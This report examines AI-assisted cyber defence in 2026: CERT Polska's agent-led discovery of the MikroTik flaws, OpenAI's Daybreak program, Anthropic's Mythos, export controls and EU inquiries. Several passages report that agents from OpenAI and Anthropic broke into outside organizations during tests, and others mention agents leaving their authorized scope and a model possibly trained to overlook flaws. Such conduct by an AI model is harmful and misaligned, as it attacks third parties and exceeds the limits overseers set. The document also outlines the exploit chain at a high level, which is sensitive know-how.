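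CVE-2026-67279 let an attacker request new encryption keys in the middle of logging in. The router would replace the keys and then go straight to the stage where it accepts commands, as if the login had succeeded. The attacker still had no privileges at that point, but could gain them through CVE-2026-86060, a flaw that made the router's login program treat a username beginning with a hyphen as an instruction. Sending such a username let the attacker choose their own level of access. CERT Polska named the combination MikroTrick.

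#### What people did and what the models did

CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) credits the agency's researcher Sławomir Rozbicki with discovering some of the flaws that MikroTik fixed on 3 September. Rozbicki had reported them privately so that MikroTik could prepare patches before attackers learned of the flaws. CERT Polska had planned to publish the details when the patches came out, but MikroTik released the patches sooner than the agency expected.

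The team found CVE-2026-86060 while checking whether MikroTik's patches had fixed the reported flaws. It compared the old and new versions of RouterOS and noticed an extra check on usernames that was unrelated to its own reports. Router owners had meanwhile posted logs online showing a failed login by a user called "-2", followed by the creation of a new administrator account. The team combined the two clues, identified the flaw within an hour and sent MikroTik a working demonstration.

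CERT Polska reported at most five of the six flaws before MikroTik patched them. MikroTik had already fixed the sixth, and attackers were already using it, when the agency worked out what it was. That analysis let administrators look for the right traces in their logs, but the agency was not the first to find the flaw. Short summaries of the case omit this and credit the agency with finding six vulnerabilities with OpenAI's help.

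Antipov (2026), in *ИИ разобрал патч MikroTik за час и нашёл полный вход без пароля*, gives the most detail on the models' part. CERT Polska built a laboratory of 40 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Between them, they covered 24 releases of RouterOS. AI agents using GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol then did much of the analysis:

- They operated the virtual machines themselves and compared different releases.
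- They took apart compiled programs with Ghidra and radare2, two standard tools for working out what software does without its source code.
- They compared the router's behavior with the published SSH standard.
- They tried steps of the login process in unusual orders, including the change of keys before login that exposed CVE-2026-67279.

The last job suits an agent well because the SSH standard allows a change of keys at many points, and testing each point on many versions would be tedious for a person. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a Daybreak Red model, so CERT Polska's use of it is the clearest sign that any agency in the November post has used a higher-tier model.

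According to Antipov's headline, AI took apart the patch in an hour and found a way in without a password. The article itself gives CERT Polska's staff a larger role, and Zorz also reports that researchers directed the work. People chose RouterOS as the target and built the laboratory. Neither article separates what the agents did in that hour from what the team did. Logs from router owners were also a big clue.

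#### How the team checked the findings

A model can easily report a fault in the test setup as a flaw in the product. According to Antipov, CERT Polska's specialists therefore confirmed each hypothesis in an isolated laboratory. They repeated the tests on clean systems, compared several releases, and ran negative checks, in which the attack should fail. For example, if an attack that supposedly depends on a crafted username also works with an ordinary one, the explanation is wrong. The team had also saved 39 snapshots of its machines, which would have let it restore them to a known state between tests.

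MikroTik's decision to release fixes is further evidence that the flaws were real. Attackers were using two of the flaws, which also confirmed this.

CERT Polska's 5 September warning, *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), says the patches prevent the attacks seen so far. This is good evidence that MikroTik closed the MikroTrick route, but it doesn't show that all six fixes would stop every possible attack. CERT Polska also said it couldn't rule out other, unknown vulnerabilities.

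Installing the patch doesn't undo an earlier break-in. MikroTik added a startup check for known signs of a break-in, but CERT Polska warned that a compromised router could still pass it, and told administrators to look for unfamiliar users, scripts and tunnels themselves.

#### Attackers got there first

CERT Polska found evidence of attacks since at least 2 September, a day before MikroTik patched the flaws. This contradicts Mills, who writes that the patches came before anyone exploited them. The Hacker News reports that in some cases the intruders had probably copied the router's configuration. More than 122,000 devices may have been reachable from the internet in early September, according to Antipov, but this estimate doesn't show how many were compromised.

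The case is still a success for CERT Polska, because its research and warnings helped owners protect themselves. But it also shows how little time defenders may have. In its July paper, ENISA had warned that attackers were likely to have exploits before fixes were released, as happened here. It also noted that more frequent patches may cause more service disruptions, so administrators can't install every patch immediately without testing.

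MikroTik had withheld details to give administrators time to update, but CERT Polska's patch comparison revealed the most important one in only an hour. That speed is also a problem, because a criminal group with similar skills and models might have been about as fast. Withholding the details probably still delayed less capable attackers.

### The same work without the models

None of these cases includes a comparison with the same work done without the models. CERT Polska's researchers are skilled, and people were finding serious flaws in RouterOS long before AI agents could help. Antipov reports that the agents automated work that used to take much longer, but gives no figure for the time saved. It is unclear whether Rozbicki would have found the same flaws without the models, or how much later.

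A fair test would give two equally experienced teams the old and new versions of RouterOS and the logs that owners posted, but let only one team use the models. No one on either team could have read about MikroTrick. Because the answer has been online since September, the models would need to have been trained before then and work without internet access.

ENISA and CERT-EU could test their approach more easily by giving the same 27 projects and the same number of hours to reviewers who use only conventional code scanners, then sending those reviewers' findings to the same maintainers. The comparison should count serious flaws separately, because 20 trivial findings may be worth less than one that lets an attacker in. It should also count the flaws both groups found, since the models add little if a cheaper scanner would have caught the same ones. Running each company's models separately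 would give OpenAI the confirmation rate it currently lacks.

NATO could do something similar without publishing any weaknesses. The NCIA could compare how long its teams take to get from a reported flaw to an installed fix, and how many staff hours they spend, with and without the models. It would need to assign the flaws at random, because teams might otherwise save the models for the hardest flaws, which would make the models look slower than they are.

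## The wider defender program and dependence on one supplier

OpenAI didn't build Daybreak for NATO. Thousands of other defenders were already using Daybreak when OpenAI announced the alliance's access, and most of the program's rules and tools were months old. NATO therefore got a program that others had already tried. But OpenAI sets the rules for every customer, and it changed them several times in 2026.

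### From 17 companies to 2,000 organizations and workspaces

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with a select group of partners. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), posted on 16 April, names 17 companies that had signed up. Eight are banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and the rest are technology and security companies such as Nvidia and Cisco. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

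The program then grew quickly.

| 2026 | What OpenAI added | Who stood to gain most |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber | A select group of partners |
| April | More companies, then governments "at every level" | Large American companies and public bodies |
| May | Daybreak and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security teams, including some in Europe |
| August | Daybreak Blue and Red, and a larger partner program | Customers of security companies |
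| September | A $1 billion commitment | American essential services with small budgets |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

By 3 September, defenders in 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organization can have several workspaces, so the number of organizations may be well below 2,000. The users already included defense and law enforcement organizations.

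The partner program reaches organizations that may never apply to OpenAI. On 10 August, OpenAI listed consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini among its partners, along with security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. A water company could hire one of these partners to test its systems. After they agreed on what to test, the partner would run the model and review the findings. The company would get the results but no access to the model. By September, partners were offering more than 35 products and services built on Daybreak models.

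OpenAI announced the $1 billion commitment in the same September post. It wants defenders to use the money within six months, by early March 2027. The post describes the commitment once as subsidized access alone and once as access with training, technical support and partnerships. Either way, much of it is a discount on OpenAI's own product, so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion.

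The wider defender program puts water systems, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks in the United States first. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says teams used this support to check code and settings and to develop patches while water service continued.

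OpenAI said it planned to extend the commitment to partner countries "in the coming weeks". Ukraine's free access, announced 20 days later, fits that plan. NATO is a less obvious candidate, because the money is for defenders with limited resources.

### What is particular to NATO

NATO gets access through the ordinary program, and the work OpenAI lists for NATO is ordinary Daybreak work. The NCIA's role is unusual because it gives other parts of NATO access to the models themselves, while OpenAI's partners keep the models and pass on only results.

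The closest parallel is an American pilot that OpenAI announced in September with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of state and local bodies defend their networks. The pilot gives a first group of public agencies and water systems training and access to Daybreak. If it works, OpenAI hopes to offer the center's other members something similar.

All of those members are in one country, though, and NATO's staff come from 32. An American rule against foreign users would barely affect a water utility in Ohio, but it could stop much of the NCIA's work.

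### OpenAI's case for broad access

OpenAI expects attackers to get much better models soon. In late August, it published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 150 supporting organizations. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common "in the coming months" and asked governments to speed up trusted access programs. If they are right, defenders have a short head start, and those who don't get the tools in time will benefit little from it.

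Sasha Baker made a similar case in April, when OpenAI opened the program to governments. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Baker said OpenAI had to help everyone who needs cyber defense, not just "the Fortune 50". This was a change of direction, since most of the companies OpenAI had named two weeks earlier were large American corporations.

The best reason for broad access is that much security work has to happen at each organization. A software company can fix a flaw in its product, but it can't install the fix at a hospital or find an old server that the staff there have forgotten. CERT Polska's work on MikroTik's routers also supports OpenAI's case, because a program limited to the largest technology companies would probably have left out the Polish response team, and possibly the routers too.

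Broad access also makes OpenAI a more attractive target, since someone who got into its systems might reach models or data that many defenders rely on. In April, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI regarded insider risk as a major concern and was improving its access controls and monitoring.

### Anthropic's case for starting small

Anthropic released its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which *Anthropic's Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos* (DeCesare, 2026) describes as a cross-industry initiative to strengthen cybersecurity. Only about 40 organizations had Mythos Preview at first. Anthropic said a slower, more cautious approach was needed because hackers with AI had set off an arms race.

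If the makers of widely used software get the model first, they can fix their products before attackers have anything comparable. One fix to a popular browser protects hundreds of millions of people, including those whose employers would never have applied to Glasswing.

A smaller group also gives thieves fewer accounts to steal. If each organization has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having its access stolen and used in an attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 4% with 40 organizations and about 86% with 2,000.

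The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because many of its 2,000 organizations and workspaces may have only Daybreak Blue, where the general-purpose models still refuse most of the riskiest requests. But the example shows why OpenAI needs stricter vetting and monitoring than a program with 40 members would.

Allied governments bore much of the burden of Anthropic's caution. The Decoder reported in the spring that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority able to test Mythos directly. Sharecast News (2026) reported that by 11 May, when OpenAI was "proactively offering" its new cyber model to the European Commission, the Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic.

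It is hard to tell which approach has prevented more harm without figures on how often people misused each company's models and how many serious flaws each group of users fixed. The best-known incidents of the summer don't help with the comparison, because they happened during the companies' own tests and a different customer list would not have prevented them. In those tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organizations.

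### How far apart the companies are now

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version of the model, by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the talks over access took five months and that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

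OpenAI became more cautious with its strongest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, and gave it to selected Red customers first. This looks more like Glasswing than the approach Baker promised in April.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early participants | 17 named companies, plus grant recipients and two government institutes | About 40 organizations |
| Strongest cyber model | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red customers first | Mythos 5, for a limited number of approved users |
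| First talks with the Commission | OpenAI offered access in May | About five months of negotiation |
| ENISA's access in September | Testing GPT-6 Astra | Testing Mythos 5 |

The main remaining difference is below the top level, where OpenAI has a large program for defenders who need fewer refusals but not the most powerful model. Most public agencies are probably in that group.

### What an agency could lose

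OpenAI decides who gets access, which models they can use, what they pay and which rules they follow. Baker told CNN that OpenAI shouldn't "be the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", but the company still approves every customer. The outside guidance he mentioned came from the White House, which does little to reassure a European agency worried about American control.

OpenAI has used these powers often, usually for sensible reasons. It released three restricted cyber models between May and November. It required individual users to adopt hardware keys by a deadline or lose access, and it removed some Blue accounts because of its own verification error.

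Switching to a new model can disrupt an agency's work even if the model is better. Suppose Inês's team has spent two months writing instructions for an agent that checks patches. The new model might refuse a step that the old one carried out, or write shorter reports that omit details the team needs. The team would have to test everything again before relying on it. The end of a discount can also disrupt the work. An agency that could afford to check every patch might be able to check only a fifth of them at full price, and would have to choose which ones to skip.

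The damage from losing access would depend on what an agency uses the models for. If OpenAI had cut off CERT Polska in October, MikroTik's September patches would still have worked. The agency's researchers would have kept their laboratory and knowledge of RouterOS, though their next project might have taken longer. An agency that uses AI agents to investigate every suspicious login would be worse off, because unexamined alerts would start to accumulate the same day.

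A contract could reduce some of these risks by requiring several months' notice before OpenAI retires a model or raises a price, and by letting the customer export its agents' notes and test results. An agency can also protect itself by keeping enough trained staff to do the most urgent work without the models. That is expensive, and managers may be tempted to skip it when the models are working well.

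### What happened when Washington intervened

A contract with OpenAI couldn't override a US export order, such as the June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's most capable cyber models.

*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview after the order, while Anthropic shut down other versions. They included Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems. ENISA lost its access. It is unclear how much ENISA had been able to do with the model before then, since BDM describes September as the month when the EU finally got Mythos 5.

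American users also got the newer model back first. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reports that the US had cleared Anthropic to restore it to some of them by 27 June. The government lifted the controls three days later, but ENISA did not get access until September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The US government may not have caused the whole delay, because the Commission and Anthropic were still negotiating.

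NATO might fare better than ENISA did. The United States is a member, its officers work in NATO's commands, and it has good reason to keep the alliance's networks safe. But if a rule based on nationality applied to the NCIA, Danish and Turkish staff would lose access to the model while American colleagues on the same shift kept it.

The order applied to Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's customers could face similar restrictions, since the White House had also limited access to one of OpenAI's models.

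### Other suppliers and open-weight models

InternetUA lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak security company ESET alongside OpenAI as NATO technology suppliers. Having more suppliers doesn't always reduce dependence on OpenAI, though. Palo Alto Networks is one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners, so a customer could buy from both companies and still depend on the same model. Before counting a product as a backup, the NCIA would have to ask which model it runs on and whether the supplier could switch to another.

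Anthropic is a more independent alternative, and ENISA's use of both companies' models shows that a public agency can work with two suppliers. If OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew a model, ENISA could turn to Anthropic. But both companies are American, so using both offers little protection against a US government decision to restrict access.

An open-weight model would protect an agency from both problems. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't switch it off, and a new export order couldn't remove a copy the agency already had. The agency's prompts would also stay inside its own network.

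The agency would have to buy and maintain the computers, though, and keep agents within their authorized scope itself. It would also have to decide whether to trust the developer. A senior NATO official named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of cyber threats, so the alliance would presumably be wary of a Chinese model even on a computer with no internet connection. Its developer could have trained it to overlook certain flaws, which would be hard to detect.

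An open-weight model can be useful without matching GPT-6 Cyber. In their August letter, OpenAI and the other signatories advised organizations to use capable, cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. An agency could follow this advice by running an open-weight model over all its code and sending only the difficult cases to OpenAI. If the agency lost access to OpenAI's models, it could continue most of the work.

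Some European officials have also argued against focusing too much on any single model. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the EU needed to "de-mystify the myth that this discussion is all about Mythos", IAPP reported. While it waited for access, the Commission planned to rely on existing laws, including the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires connected devices to be secure by design. By one industry group's count, 21 of the EU's 27 countries had passed national laws to implement NIS2. Better passwords and faster patching help an agency regardless of which model it uses, if any.

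### The NCIA's plan to compare products

Dylan Browne wants the NCIA to learn from its use of the models before it makes buying decisions. The full statement, which Zorz quotes, begins "As we scale adoption", so the agency expects its use to grow while it learns.

Doing it in that order makes sense because a short trial with a few experts would reveal little about what the models cost when hundreds of people use them. But the NCIA will mostly learn about OpenAI's models this way, and every agent its staff build for Codex will make switching a little harder. To compare suppliers fairly, it would need to test competing models on the same tasks before switching becomes too hard.

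Price per token would be a poor basis for comparison. The table shows two made-up models reviewing the same software, with an engineer spending four hours checking each report at $100 an hour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for using the model | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |
| Real flaws among them | 9 | 8 |
| Cost of checking the reports | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost per real flaw | $1,556 | $1,500 |

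Model A's bill is two and a half times as high, but each real flaw costs only about 4% more to find. Model A is probably the better buy if its extra flaw is serious. The NCIA would also want to know how often each model leaves its authorized scope and how much switching to a competitor would cost.

A contest like the NCIA's current one for air command systems would also give NATO a tested backup, if NATO kept paying for some access to the runner-up.

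### The European Commission's inquiries

EU bodies use OpenAI's models while the European Commission examines whether the company handles them safely. The inquiries concern the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

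Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that the office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, but that the unit responsible had only 36 people. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks and AI that acts outside human control.

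*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. By mid-October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

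Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring is the most relevant to Daybreak, because OpenAI relies on it to catch approved users who misuse their access. But the reported incidents involved the companies' own tests, not the work of agencies like CERT Polska.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organizations based in the EU.

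The biggest legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers say it covers the incidents because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption for testing a model before its release doesn't apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers were real. OpenAI could reply that it never meant the test to extend beyond the laboratory.

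If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Foo mentions fines of up to 7%, but those are for other violations of the Act. A fine wouldn't directly affect ENISA or the national agencies. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, which could take a tool away from the EU's defenders. The Commission would probably try lesser measures first, such as requiring better containment during tests.

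The EU is both OpenAI's customer and its regulator, which creates a conflict of interest. The Commission might hesitate to punish a company whose models help protect EU institutions, and OpenAI might hope that generous access has this effect. The division of work within the EU reduces this risk, since ENISA uses the models to find flaws and the AI Office enforces the law. ENISA's access to Anthropic's models also makes it easier for the Commission to be strict with OpenAI, though this helps less if the Commission acts against both companies at once.

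The AI Office also depends less on the companies' goodwill than it did in May, when the Commission could examine a model only if its developer agreed. After months of using the models, ENISA could help the regulators by telling them how often a model leaves its authorized scope in ordinary work. The AI Office would otherwise have to learn this from the companies or from its own tests.
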